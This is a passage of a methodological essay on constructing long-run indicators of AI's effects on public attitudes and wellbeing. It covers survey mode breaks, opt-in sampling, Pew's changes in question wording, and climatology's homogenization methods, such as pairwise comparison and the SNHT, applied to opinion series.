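# Building long-run indicators of AI's effects on public attitudes and wellbeing

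## What a long-run indicator is and why its records break

A long-run indicator is a published series that tracks one stated quantity over decades, such as the unemployment rate or the average temperature of the Earth's surface. Statistical offices and polling organisations also publish indicators of how people think and feel, such as the average score that adults in a country give their own lives. Statisticians estimate such an average from records because nobody observes it directly. A record is one source's series of observations, such as the answers to one survey question, the posts on one platform or the visits to one hospital system.

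A long-run indicator of AI's effects on attitudes and wellbeing would have to run from before most people had used AI until well after it became ordinary. But the records it would draw on changed during the same period. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Twitter announced the end of free access to its data in February 2023, as *Navigating the Post-API Dilemma* (2024) recounts, and Reddit soon followed. In 2024 Meta announced that it would close CrowdTangle, a tool for studying its platforms, which *Post-Post-API Age* (2025) describes as part of the same series of closures. The remaining official research channels are a doubtful substitute, because an audit, *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026), found that the data they return differ systematically from what users see.

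Survey methods also changed. Of the American pollsters who published national surveys in both 2016 and 2022, 61% changed how they found or interviewed people in between, according to Pew Research Center's *How Public Polling Has Changed in the 21st Century* (2023). Live telephone interviews were the most common method in the early 2000s, but by 2022 only 10% of the pollsters relied on them alone. The European Social Survey, which covers about thirty countries, used only face-to-face interviews from 2002 to 2018. *Delivering the European Social Survey's mixed-mode round* (Hanson, Fitzgerald and Reece, 2026) describes its switch to web and paper forms. In most countries, half the 2025–26 sample answers an interviewer and half fills in a form, and from 2027–28 the forms replace the interviews. Nine countries had already switched during the pandemic. The European Social Survey advises caution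 in comparing those countries' results over time, because people may answer differently when an interviewer is present and because different people may take part.

The source of the respondents matters as well. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, put trap questions to 11,114 Americans in an opt-in survey, the kind that people join through advertisements or sign-up pages. Eighteen percent claimed at least one thing that was almost certainly false, such as having visited the International Space Station. Panels that pollsters recruit offline by random sampling are generally immune to this. In an earlier Pew comparison, 8% of opt-in respondents said yes to at least ten of sixteen yes/no questions, many of them about rare experiences, against 1% to 2% in randomly recruited panels. A pollster who moved such a question from a random panel to an opt-in sample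 would probably record a rise in whatever rare thing it asked about. (Chatbots posing as respondents do not yet seem to be a large part of the problem, going by the research described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026).)

A record based on text can also break when AI starts writing some of the text, and estimates of how much it writes depend on the method used. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million web pages and estimated that about 24% contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. Pew Research Center found signs of AI writing on only one in ten of the pages it sampled a month earlier. According to Visokay and colleagues, Pew counted English-language pages that one detector flagged, while their own estimate covered all languages and corrected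 for detectors' errors. They also found that AI text was more common in English, so the difference in language should have raised Pew's figure.

A jump in a series from these years may therefore reflect a change in society or a change in measurement, and the series alone is not enough to tell which.

### Three things to measure

Discussions of AI's effects on people tend to run together three quantities that need separate indicators.

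Attitudes towards AI are what people think of the technology, such as whether they trust it, fear it or want governments to restrain it. Pollsters have some years of data on these attitudes, and Pew Research Center's *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* draws on five years of surveys. A particular weakness of these series is that AI itself changes while the wording of the questions stays the same. Someone asked about "artificial intelligence" in 2021 probably pictured something different from what a respondent pictures now.

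AI may also change attitudes on other matters, such as trust in the news, in government and in strangers, even when the survey questions don't mention AI. Some surveys began asking these questions long before ChatGPT, which gives analysts a baseline, but many things besides AI also affect the answers.

Wellbeing concerns how people's own lives go. The OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), which sets guidelines for national statistical offices, defines subjective wellbeing as good mental states, including people's evaluations of their lives and their emotional reactions to events. The definition leaves out trust in government and other perceptions of the outside world. This distinction matters because a person can disapprove of AI and still be content, or be fond of a chatbot and still be miserable. An index that averaged the three quantities could stay the same while people came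 to like AI more and grew less happy.

### Evaluations, emotions and two rival questions

Wellbeing can be evaluative, meaning a person's considered judgement of their life, or affective, meaning what they feel from day to day. The OECD adds eudaimonia, a sense of meaning and of living well, but countries still measure it in different ways, so it is less useful for building a long series.

The Gallup World Poll measures life evaluation with the Cantril ladder, which asks people to imagine steps numbered from 0, their worst possible life, to 10, their best possible life, and to say where they stand. In *International evidence on happiness and social media*, a chapter of the World Happiness Report, Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues (2026) rank countries by their average answer over three years, using about 1,000 answers per country per year. They measure positive emotions by averaging yes/no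 answers about laughter, enjoyment and learning something interesting, and negative emotions by averaging answers about worry, sadness and anger.

Life evaluations and emotions don't always move together. Between 2006–2010 and 2023–2025, average ladder scores rose significantly in 79 of 136 countries and fell significantly in 41. Helliwell and colleagues also report that negative emotions are becoming more common in every region of the world, although anger has become less common everywhere. An indicator called "wellbeing" could therefore rise or fall depending on which question it uses. AI might well affect the two differently. For example, a companion chatbot could make someone's evenings more pleasant without changing how they rate their life.

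Even within evaluative wellbeing, surveys use two different questions, life satisfaction and the ladder. Most statistical offices ask about life satisfaction, meaning how satisfied people are with their life as a whole, all things considered. By 2023, close to 90% of OECD countries collected it. *Are international happiness rankings reliable?* (2025) tests whether the two questions rank countries in the same order, using the Gallup World Poll, the World Values Survey and the newer Global Flourishing Study. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 would mean no relation.

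| Rankings compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Ladder and life satisfaction, both from Gallup (2007–2010) | 0.92 |
| Ladder and life satisfaction, both from Global Flourishing Study (2023) | 0.59 |
| Ladder from Gallup, life satisfaction from World Values Survey | 0.66 |
| Life satisfaction from both Gallup and World Values Survey | 0.69 |
| Ladder from both Gallup and Global Flourishing Study | 0.80 |

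Wording alone cannot explain these numbers. The two questions agree well in Gallup's poll but poorly in the Global Flourishing Study. The choice of countries does not explain the difference, because the figure is 0.94 in Gallup's data for the same 22 countries. Asking the same question does not guarantee agreement either, as the 0.69 for life satisfaction shows. Egypt is the oddest case, ranking near the top of the Global Flourishing Study on life satisfaction and near the bottom on the ladder. Among Egyptians at every step of the ladder, the most common life-satisfaction answer was 10, and 14% of all Egyptian respondents answered 5 on the ladder and 10 on life satisfaction.

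Gallup's national averages are highly reproducible from year to year, and the gaps between surveys are larger than the changes within a country over time. Income, unemployment, marriage and other circumstances also relate to Gallup's ladder and the World Values Survey's life-satisfaction question in much the same way, even in Egypt. Either question can therefore track change over time, as long as the indicator uses the same one throughout. Bangladesh's average is 3.1 points higher on the life-satisfaction question than on the ladder, so joining the two records would create a false jump larger than almost any real change in national wellbeing.

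### What climatologists did about moved thermometers

Climate scientists have dealt with a similar problem for decades. A weather station may have a century of daily temperature records, but in that time its keepers may have moved it, replaced the thermometer or changed the hour of reading, or a town may have grown up around it. Peterson, Easterling and colleagues (1998), in *Homogeneity Adjustments of In Situ Atmospheric Climate Data*, call a series homogeneous when only weather and climate cause its variations. Most long series are not homogeneous. Some changes cause a sudden artificial shift, called a break, while others, such as the growth of a town, cause a gradual one, called drift. Homogenization is the process of finding and removing both.

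A jump in a station's record may reflect a real change in the weather, so climatologists check it against evidence from outside the record. One source is metadata, the documented history of the station, though it is often incomplete and sometimes wrong. Another is a parallel run, in which the old and new instruments operate side by side, preferably for at least a year to cover every season. The third is a reference series, a record, often made from neighbouring stations, that shares the weather of the station under test but not its artificial changes. Subtracting the reference series from the station's record gives a difference series, in which the shared weather cancels out and a break is easier to see.

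Peterson and colleagues describe how this worked when many American stations replaced liquid-in-glass thermometers with electronic ones. For each station that switched, analysts took the five best-correlated neighbours that had kept the old instrument and subtracted their temperatures from the station's. They aligned hundreds of these difference series by the month of the switch and averaged them, which reduced local noise and revealed the effect of the new thermometer as a step. The step was spread over several months, apparently because some of the recorded switching dates were wrong.

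These corrections change the results. Chan, Gebbie and Huybers (2024), in *An Improved Ensemble of Land Surface Air Temperatures Since 1880*, found that homogenization adds 0.16 °C per century to the raw warming trend over land, or about 0.2 °C of the 1.65 °C of warming since the 1880s. Research groups' estimates still differ by as much as 0.2 °C for the decades before 1940, so the corrections are themselves uncertain.

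Climatologists also have to estimate temperatures from before there were thermometers. They do this with proxies, indirect measures such as the width of tree rings, which they calibrate against measured temperatures from years that have both. Similarly, the mood of online posts is a proxy for wellbeing. *Online and Survey Representations of Well-Being* (Iacus, Porro and Qi, 2026) compared wellbeing expressed in geolocated tweets with wellbeing reported in the World Values Survey. The tweet measures agreed closely with one another, and the survey measures agreed with one another slightly less closely. Across 30 countries, however, the correlation between the two sources was only 0.25, with a margin of error that includes zero. A comparison between countries cannot show whether tweets follow change within a country, but the result shows that measures from a proxy can agree with one another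 without being valid.

Tracking AI's effects on wellbeing differs from tracking temperature in two ways. A new thermometer still measures temperature in degrees, but no instrument measures wellbeing directly. AI, the suspected cause, also writes part of the text that analysts would use to measure its effects, whereas a warming climate doesn't alter the temperature records.

### The measurement equation

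A single equation holds these ideas together:

y(i,t) = a(i,t) + b(i)·θ(t) + e(i,t)

Here y(i,t) is the value of record i at time t, and θ(t) is the true quantity, for instance the average life evaluation of a country's adults. The offset a(i,t) is how far the record is above or below where it should be. A break is a sudden shift in a(i,t), and drift is a gradual one. The sensitivity b(i) is how much the record moves when θ moves by one unit. The noise e(i,t) is what remains, mostly chance variation in who answered.

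Surveying more people reduces noise but doesn't reduce an offset. If single ladder answers have a standard deviation of 2 points (an assumed figure), the average of 1,000 answers has a standard error of 2/√1000, or about 0.06, and more respondents would shrink it further. An offset distorts a trend only when it changes, so Gallup's ladder can be useful over time, even where other surveys disagree with its level, as long as its offset stays constant.

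Each stage estimates a different part of the equation. Homogenization estimates the changes in a, and calibration estimates b. Combination estimates θ from the corrected records. Statisticians call θ a latent variable because they infer it from several imperfect records. Attribution estimates how much of the change in θ is due to AI. The data cannot determine the absolute level of θ, because adding a constant c to θ and subtracting b(i)·c from every offset leaves every y unchanged, so analysts have to choose one record to set the scale.

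Suppose that true life evaluation falls from 7.0 to 6.8 between two years, and that there is no noise. Survey A moves from telephone to web in the second year, which lowers its answers by 0.3. Survey B uses face-to-face interviews in both years and always reads 0.1 too high. Index C scores the mood of posts from 0 to 100, with an offset of 15 and a sensitivity of 5.

| Invented record | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
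|---|---|---|---|
| Survey A (telephone, then web) | 7.0 | 6.5 | −0.5 |
| Survey B (face to face) | 7.1 | 6.9 | −0.2 |
| Index C (posts) | 50 | 49 | −1 |

An analyst who sees only the table can subtract B from A, which gives −0.1 in the first year and −0.4 in the second. Because A and B have the same sensitivity, the subtraction cancels the real fall and leaves a step of −0.3. If their sensitivities differed, part of θ would remain in the difference. The analyst learns from the metadata that A changed its method and B did not, and so adds 0.3 to A's second figure to get 6.8. In earlier years C moved five points for each point on the ladder, so its b is 5 and its drop of one point means a drop of 0.2 in θ. All three records then agree on a fall of 0.2. If separate evidence indicates that life evaluation would have reached 6.85 without AI, then AI accounts for 0.05 of the fall, or a quarter.

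The equation treats the sensitivity b as fixed, but AI-written text can change it. Suppose AI starts writing a quarter of C's posts, in a tone unrelated to anyone's mood. Only the other three quarters still reflect people's moods, so b drops from 5 to 3.75. An analyst who kept dividing by 5 would understate every later change in wellbeing.

The break is harder to detect if survey B also moves to the web in the second year and loses the same 0.3. Both surveys then fall by 0.5 and their difference stays at −0.1, so comparing them does not reveal the break. Climatologists have had the same problem in Finland, which changed the rain gauges across its whole network in 1909 and again in 1981, leaving no unchanged Finnish stations nearby for comparison. In the example, only index C would give any sign of a problem, and a sceptic could as easily attribute that to the platform. Running both methods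 in parallel would settle the matter, because the old one would still give 6.8 while the new one gave 6.5. Gallup has tested its monthly American survey by telephone and web in parallel since 2021. It found that a switch could shift many of its long-running measures, and decided to stay on the telephone while it studied how to correct for the difference.

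## Choosing what to measure and which records to use

Designers of an indicator should write down what it will measure before they look at any data, because surveys on what seems to be the same topic can produce different results. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of Americans who answered negatively about AI rose by 2 percentage points according to Pew Research Center (2026), by 8 according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), and by 11 according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A designer who chose among these surveys after seeing the results could report either stability or a sharp turn against AI.

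### Writing down the target

A target has four parts: the population, the quantity, the interval between measurements and the smallest change worth detecting. For example, a target might be "the share of US adults who feel more concern than excitement about AI, measured every June, precisely enough to detect a change of four percentage points from one year to the next".

The choice of population matters because attitudes in different groups can move in opposite directions. Pew asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who are more concerned has stayed between 50% and 52% since 2023. But *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that over the same three years this share rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to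 47% among those aged 50 to 64. An indicator for all adults would have missed both changes. Its designers can avoid this by naming in advance the age groups they will publish results for, which also stops them from searching for an interesting group later.

An indicator has to measure something more specific than "attitudes" or "wellbeing". In early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked Americans how AI would affect mental health and wellbeing over the next ten years (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). About 48% expected a negative effect and 17% a positive one. Although the question is about wellbeing, it measures people's attitude towards AI, not their wellbeing.

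How often to measure depends on what the indicator is for. An annual survey can follow a slow trend, but it cannot date a turning point precisely. *Support for AI Development* (Jones 2026) describes an automated survey that has asked 11 Americans every day since April 2024 how far they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence". On a scale from −3 to +3, average support rose by about 0.41 points a year until April 2025 and then fell by 0.98 points a year. Jones dates the turn to 18 April 2025, with a standard error of 19 days, but calls this analysis speculative.

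With only eleven answers a day, each daily figure is uncertain by about a point in either direction. Averaging over 30 days reduces this uncertainty, but probably by less than Jones reports. He gives a margin of about 0.05 for his 30-day averages, but the spread of individual answers implied by his comparison of men and women would give a margin of about 0.18 for 330 people. The fall from 0.99 in the first 30 days to 0.46 in the last 30 is large enough to be real with either margin.

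How small a change is worth detecting is a matter of judgement, but whether a record can detect it is a matter of arithmetic. For an 80% chance of detecting a real change between two independent samples, at the usual 5% significance level, the change must be at least

2.8 × √(s₁² + s₂²)

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard errors of the two results. Pew's margin of error was 1.6 points in June 2025 and 1.8 points in June 2026. A margin of error is 1.96 standard errors, so the standard errors were about 0.82 and 0.92, and the smallest reliably detectable change was 3.4 points. The rise in concern from 50% to 52% between those surveys could easily be chance.

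Detecting a two-point change would take about 16,000 interviews in each survey. This assumes that weighting, which counts some respondents more than others to make the sample match the population, increases the variance by two thirds, as it does in Annenberg's survey. The number of interviews alone is a poor guide to precision. Pew published the same margin of error for its 2021 survey of 10,260 people as for its 2025 survey of 5,023.

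Interviewing the same people again is a cheaper way to gain precision. Of the 1,320 adults in Annenberg's summer 2026 survey, 1,241 had also answered in the spring. Comparing the two full samples gave a margin of error of 4.8 percentage points for the change in the share who expected AI to harm the country. Comparing each person's two answers reduced it to 3.7. Such a panel needs new members regularly, however, because its existing members age.

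The same arithmetic limits what a wellbeing indicator can detect. If single answers on the Cantril ladder have a standard deviation of 2 points, as the previous section assumed, two annual samples of 1,000 can reliably detect only changes of about 0.25 points or more. Detecting the 0.05-point drop that AI caused in that section's invented example would take about 25,000 answers a year, even with perfect random sampling and no breaks in the series.

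### What makes a record usable

A record should start before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, because otherwise it has no baseline. Several earlier measurements are better than one, since a single measurement shows a level but no trend. Pew had asked its question only once before the release, in November 2021. Its next survey took place in December 2022, about two weeks after the release.

The wording of a question should stay the same, and when one record replaces another, the two should overlap. For example, from 2020 to 2022 Jones ran a weekly survey that asked how much people opposed or supported the development of AI. In April 2022 the average was 4.48 on a scale from 1 to 7, which corresponds to 0.48 on a scale from −3 to +3. When he started the daily survey two years later, the average was 0.99. Support may have doubled, or people may find it easier to agree with a supportive statement,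 as in the daily survey, than to choose between opposing and supporting. He never ran the two surveys at the same time, so the earlier one can't provide a baseline for the later one.

Whoever keeps the record should also preserve its metadata and the individual answers. Statistical offices revise their population figures, and pollsters change the characteristics they weight by. An analyst who has the individual answers, and not just the published percentages, can apply one weighting scheme to every year. Jones publishes every answer, so anyone can recalculate his margins of error.

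Few records meet all these conditions, but one that doesn't can still serve a narrower purpose. For example, a survey that began in 2023 has no data from before ChatGPT, but it may help reveal a later break in an older record.

### Random and opt-in samples

The analyst also needs to know how each record's respondents were recruited. In a probability sample, the pollster selects people at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, so everyone on it has a known chance of selection. Pew Research Center recruits its American Trends Panel this way, according to its *Methodology* (2026). Pew writes to random addresses from the Postal Service's file, which covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population, and invites the adult in each household who has the next birthday.

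Most people Pew approaches to join its survey panel never take part. For the June 2026 survey, 12% of those approached had answered the recruitment survey, 74% of those then invited to join had agreed, and 40% of those who joined were still active. Of the members selected for the survey, 86% responded. Multiplying these rates gives an overall response rate of 3%. Pew weights the answers to match known figures for age, education, religion, party, internet use and voting in 2024, among other things, but weighting cannot correct for unmeasured differences. If people who are wary of technology also avoid survey panels, and internet use doesn't fully capture that wariness, Pew's figures for concern will be too low.

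Opt-in panels share this problem and have a worse one. People choose to join them, and the pollster has no list from which to calculate anyone's chance of being included. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) gives an extreme example, an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to its random panel, the figure was 3%. The bogus answers described earlier, which inflate any rare response, probably explain part of the gap. Excitement about AI has also become fairly rare, at 9% in Pew's latest survey, so an opt-in sample could greatly overstate it.

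The error is also unlikely to stay constant, because an opt-in panel's membership changes with its advertising, its payments and the other work available to its members, and the pollster may not document any of this. Jones recruits through Prolific, a website where people sign up to join paid studies. Fewer than 5% of his respondents are 65 or older, far below that age group's share of American adults. He always recruits new respondents from about 90,000 eligible users, so the people he reaches in later years may differ from those who answered first.

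### The records that exist

Of the series on attitudes towards AI, Pew's best combines an early start with random sampling. Gallup and Bentley University have asked since 2023 whether AI does more harm than good, most recently in a May 2026 survey of 3,270 adults (Gallup, 2026). Quinnipiac asks a similar question by telephone about people's day-to-day lives.

The AIMS survey is as old as Pew's series and has a much longer questionnaire. Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026) reports on five waves, each with 86 questions and a new sample of 1,099 to 1,344 Americans. Many of the questions are about whether AI systems could be sentient, meaning able to feel, and how people should treat them if they were. Between 2021 and 2026, the share who think some AI systems are already sentient went from 18% to 17%, and the share who agree that people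 should treat sentient AIs with respect fell from 75% to 64%. Each wave has a margin of error of about 3 points, so only the second change is larger than chance would explain. The institute calls its samples nationally representative, but pollsters use that phrase both for random samples and for opt-in samples balanced by age, sex and region, so an analyst would need to check how the institute recruited people in each wave.

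| Record | Earliest comparable figure | Latest sample | How it finds people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | November 2021 | 3,488 (June 2026) | Panel from random addresses |
| Sentience Institute (AIMS) | November–December 2021 | 1,344 (November 2026) | To be checked for each wave |
| Gallup and Bentley University | 2023 | 3,270 (May 2026) | Randomly recruited panel |
| Jones | April 2024 | 11 a day | Opt-in website |
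| Quinnipiac University | April 2025 | 1,397 (March 2026) | Random telephone numbers |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February–March 2026 | 1,320 (June–July 2026) | Randomly recruited panel |

All six cover only the United States. Wellbeing records go back further and cover more countries. The obvious candidates for a baseline are the Gallup World Poll's ladder scores, which start in 2006, and the life-satisfaction questions asked by national statistical offices. For the latter, an analyst would have to check when each country started asking and whether it changed its question. The Global Flourishing Study is too recent for a baseline because its national figures date from 2023, but it overlaps with the older surveys and can be used to check them.

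### Five surveys compared

In November 2026, Roser compared five recent American surveys, all with random samples and published question wording. Four report the positive, middle and negative answers in full.

| Survey | Question | Positive | Middle | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | More excited or more concerned | 9% | 37% | 52% |
| Gallup | More good or more harm | 9% | 52% | 39% |
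| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Impact on the US over ten years | 18% | 35% | 39% |
| Quinnipiac University | More good or more harm in daily life | 34% | Not offered | 55% |

Quinnipiac's survey offers no middle answer, and its share of positive answers is almost four times as high as Pew's or Gallup's. The missing option could explain nearly all of the difference from Gallup, whose question is similar. To match Quinnipiac's result, a little over half of the people who chose Gallup's middle answer would have had to pick "more good" if forced to take a side, which is plausible. About three quarters of Pew's middle group would have had to pick "more excited", which is less plausible. The rest of the gap with Pew probably comes from its different question, since a person can expect AI to do more good than harm and still feel more concerned than excited.

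Quinnipiac also asked about excitement and concern separately. It found that 35% of Americans were very or somewhat excited about AI and 80% were very or somewhat concerned. These add up to 115%, so at least 15% must be both. Asking people to pick a single answer can hide this overlap. Pew's 9% is therefore the share who are more excited than concerned, not the total share who are excited.

Despite these differences, negative answers outnumber positive ones in all five surveys. Strong opinions are also mostly negative. In an October 2026 Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults for ABC News and The Washington Post, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good". The pattern also holds in both main parties in Pew's survey, where 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited, and only about one in ten in either party were more excited.

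By contrast, a poll by the research firm HarrisX found that 56% of registered voters had a favourable view of AI in July 2026 and 36% had an unfavourable one (Barrab, *Most American voters have favorable view of AI*). Voters differ from other adults, but probably not by enough to explain such a gap. People asked for their overall opinion of AI may think of its uses, while those asked about harm or concern think of its risks. Before using the poll as a record, an analyst would want to know how HarrisX found its respondents.

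The level of these indicators thus depends heavily on the question. The figure in a claim that "only 9% of Americans are positive about AI" reflects Pew's answer options as much as Americans' attitudes. Changes over time are more informative, as long as the question stays the same.

### When Pew changed its question

Pew's question changed slightly over time. Researchers can date the changes from Pew's toplines, the published documents that list each question's wording and overall results.

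| Survey | Wording and context | More concerned | More excited | Equally both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | "Artificial intelligence computer programs", with a definition in the question | 37% | 18% | 45% |
| December 2022 | "Artificial intelligence (AI)", with the definition in the question before | 38% | 15% | 46% |
| July–August 2023 | As in 2022 | 52% | 10% | 36% |
| August 2024 | As in 2022, with some telephone interviews | 51% | 11% | 38% |
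| June 2025 | As in 2024 | 50% | 10% | 38% |
| June 2026 | Same question, but no definition before it in the published version | 52% | 9% | 37% |

The 2021 version of the question began by explaining that AI computer programs learn tasks people typically do, such as recognising speech or pictures (Pew Research Center, 2022). By December 2022, the question no longer mentioned computer programs. The definition had moved to a new question just before it, about how much people had heard about AI (Pew Research Center, 2023, topline).

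Concern rose by one point between these two surveys and excitement fell by three. In its report on the second survey, Pew Research Center (2023) described the views as about the same as before. These figures do not show whether the new wording affected the answers. A rise of one point could mean that neither attitudes nor the wording moved the results much, or that real concern rose by six points while the new wording lowered the figure by five. The fall in excitement is probably too large to be chance in samples of more than 10,000, and could have come from the wording, the extra question, the events of 2022 or the first two weeks of ChatGPT. To separate these causes, Pew would have had to give the old and new versions to random halves of the same sample.

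The large jump came later, and the question's wording cannot explain it. Pew Research Center (2023) asked the same question, after the same definition, in December 2022 and in the summer of 2023. Concern rose by 14 points in less than eight months, and by between 13 and 16 points in every age group. Pew conducted both surveys entirely online, with about 11,000 members of the same panel. The change in people's answers was therefore almost certainly real. They may also have changed what they pictured as AI, since the share who had heard a lot about it rose from 26% to 33% over the same months.

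The August 2024 topline from Pew Research Center (2025) is the first in the series to include telephone interviews, a later change that is easy to overlook but probably matters little. In June 2026, only 126 of the 3,488 respondents answered by telephone, so even if their answers differed from everyone else's by 20 points, the total would move by less than one point.

The other change concerns the definition. It still came before the question about concern in June 2025 (Pew Research Center, 2025), but the published questionnaire for June 2026 starts with that question and has no definition (Pew Research Center, 2026). Pew holds back some questions for later release, so others may have come before it. The 2026 topline has a footnote about the wording in 2021 but none about this change. Concern among adults under 30 rose from 47% to 55% between the two surveys, and the missing definition might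 have contributed. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Gallup recorded a similar rise over the same year, from 36% to 47%, in the share of young adults who think AI does more harm than good.

For adults as a whole, though, the two series have not moved together. The share of people telling Gallup that AI does "more harm than good" fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in May 2025, then returned to 39% in May 2026. Support for AI development, as measured by Jones, peaked at about the time of Gallup's low point. Quinnipiac's figure for harm rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Fewer people declined to give an opinion the second time, but the share among those who gave one still rose from 54% to 62%. Pew's figure for concern also reached its lowest level since 2023 in June 2025, but the dip was only a point or two and could be due to chance.

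Sampling probably does not explain the difference between Pew and Gallup, since both use randomly recruited panels and ran their surveys within two months of each other in both years. Perhaps people change their minds about whether AI is doing harm more readily than they stop being concerned about it. If so, the two questions measure different things and should be published as separate series. Averaging them would roughly halve the 2025 dip and make it unclear which measure had changed.

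## Finding breaks by comparing records with one another

A statistical test for sudden shifts can flag a new questionnaire as readily as a real change of opinion, so Pew's documents were needed, along with its percentages, to show that the 2023 jump in concern about AI was almost certainly real. Records of online text have the same problem. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), a study of a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, found a week with about 700 posts a day, compared with an average of 125. Users may have posted much more that week, but a change in how an archive collects posts could produce a similar increase.

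Weather records mix real and artificial shifts too. According to Lund and Shi's *Changepoint Methods in Climatology*, the main American weather stations average about six moves or instrument changes per century, often on dates analysts don't know, and natural shifts in weather patterns also cause jumps. Climatologists therefore usually test the differences between stations' records instead of testing each record alone.

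Subtracting one record from another also changes the amount of noise. If two records have the same variance σ² and a correlation of r, their difference has a variance of 2σ²(1 − r). Lund, Beaulieu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Good Practices and Common Pitfalls in Climate Time Series Changepoint Techniques* that subtraction therefore reduces the variance only if r is above one half. At a correlation of 0.8, it removes 60% of the variance, which makes smaller breaks visible, but at 0.25 it increases the variance by 50%.

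### Testing the differences

The simplest reference series is an average of several neighbouring stations, but their own breaks carry over into the average, and an analyst may then attribute them to the wrong station. Menne and Williams (2009), in *Homogenization of Temperature Series via Pairwise Comparisons*, instead compare each station with each of its neighbours. In one of their simulations, the station under test had no breaks but its five neighbours had two each. Comparison with an average produced false breaks in the station's record every time, while the pairwise algorithm found none in 95% of cases.

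The algorithm starts with the 100 nearest stations and ranks them by how closely their month-to-month changes match those of the station under test. It uses changes because a break shifts every later level but only one monthly change. It then selects 40 neighbours, ensuring where possible that at least seven have data for every month, and subtracts each neighbour's record from the station's.

Each difference series then goes through the standard normal homogeneity test. This involves standardizing the series, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, and then calculating the following for every possible break date k in a series of n values:

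T(k) = k·z₁² + (n − k)·z₂²

Here z₁ is the mean of the standardized values up to k, and z₂ is the mean of the values after k. If there is no break, both means should be close to zero. A break moves one mean above zero and the other below it, and T(k) is highest at the most likely date of the break.

Because the test picks the highest of many values of T, the result can be fairly high by chance. Statisticians set the threshold by simulating many series without breaks and recording the highest T in each. Khaliq and Ouarda (2007) studied these thresholds in *On the critical values of the standard normal homogeneity test (SNHT)*. For a series of 40 values and a 5% risk of a false alarm, the published threshold is about 8.1.

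Suppose that three invented surveys, A, B and C, each ask 1,250 people a month whether AI worries them, and that about half say yes. After month 20 of 40, survey A moves from telephone to web, which raises its figure by 3 percentage points. Chance alone gives the difference between two such surveys a standard deviation of 2 points, and the step increases this to 2.5. After standardization, A−B averages −0.6 in the first 20 months and +0.6 in the last 20:

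T(20) = 20 × 0.36 + 20 × 0.36 = 14.4

This is well above the threshold of 8.1. The other two differences show which survey changed.

| Invented difference series | Mean, months 1–20 | Mean, months 21–40 | T(20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A−B | −0.60 | +0.60 | 14.4 |
| A−C | −0.55 | +0.55 | 12.1 |
| B−C | +0.10 | −0.10 | 0.4 |

The break appears in both differences that include A but not in B−C. Now suppose an accident involving AI raises worry by 8 points in all three surveys after month 30. A test of any one survey would flag the jump, but the jump cancels out of all three differences.

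### Assigning, dating and measuring a break

A break in A−B could come from either survey, so the algorithm at first counts it against both. In the example, A has a count of two, while B and C have one each. The algorithm assigns the break to the record with the highest count, subtracts the breaks this explains from its neighbours' counts, and repeats until no count is above one. Two records are not enough, because each would have a count of one. Domonkos (2021), in *Combination of using pairwise comparisons and composite reference series*, warns that noise complicates this step, since a real break may be significant in only some of the differences, or appear at slightly different dates.

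The date of a break is always somewhat uncertain. In the example, even without noise, T is above 8.1 for every split from month 15 to month 25. Menne and Williams used simulations to estimate the range of plausible dates for breaks of different sizes, and larger breaks had narrower ranges. If the station's history includes a move or a new instrument within that range, the algorithm uses the documented date. Otherwise it uses the date that occurs most often across the difference series. At Chula Vista in California, the algorithm found two breaks in the maximum temperatures, which matched documented station moves in January 1982 and April 1985.

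Metadata can also help find breaks that the search misses. An analyst who knows the date of a change needs to test only that date, which lowers the threshold from 8.1 to about 3.8. With the invented surveys, the smallest step that reaches the threshold would fall from about 2.0 points to 1.3.

The homogeneity test assumes that a series is level between breaks, so it can report drift as one or more steps. To check for this, the algorithm fits five models around each apparent break: a level line, a sloping line, a step between level lines, a step between lines with the same slope, and a step between lines with different slopes. It chooses among them using the Bayesian information criterion, which favors a close fit and penalizes every extra parameter. If the sloping line without a step scores best, the algorithm discards the break.

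Removing the steps while keeping the slopes was a mistake in some cases. At Cheesman in Colorado, minimum temperatures repeatedly drifted away from those of neighbouring stations, sometimes by more than 4 °C in five years, and then dropped back. When Menne and Williams removed only the drops, the drifts added up to an impossible trend. They therefore measured every break as a simple step between two averages, which absorbed most of the drift and brought Cheesman back into line with its neighbours. An opinion panel could show the same pattern if its members gradually became less typical of the population and the pollster replaced many of them every few years. Correcting only for the replacements would leave all the drift in the series.

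The algorithm estimates the size of a break by calculating the change in the average across it in each suitable difference series, then taking the median change so that one unusual neighbour has little influence. It requires at least three estimates, from neighbours with no breaks of their own for 24 months on either side. It also checks that the estimates are consistent enough to rule out a true size of zero. Survey A would not qualify for a correction, because it has only two neighbours and only 20 months of data on each side of the break.

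### The price of an extra break

Most long records have several breaks. Menne and Williams split a series where T is highest, test each part separately, and continue until no part has a T above its threshold. After each round of splitting, they retest the earlier breaks and remove any that are no longer significant.

Another approach, penalized segmentation, considers all the breaks together. It looks for the set of break dates that minimizes

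(sum of squared distances from each segment's mean) + β × (number of breaks)

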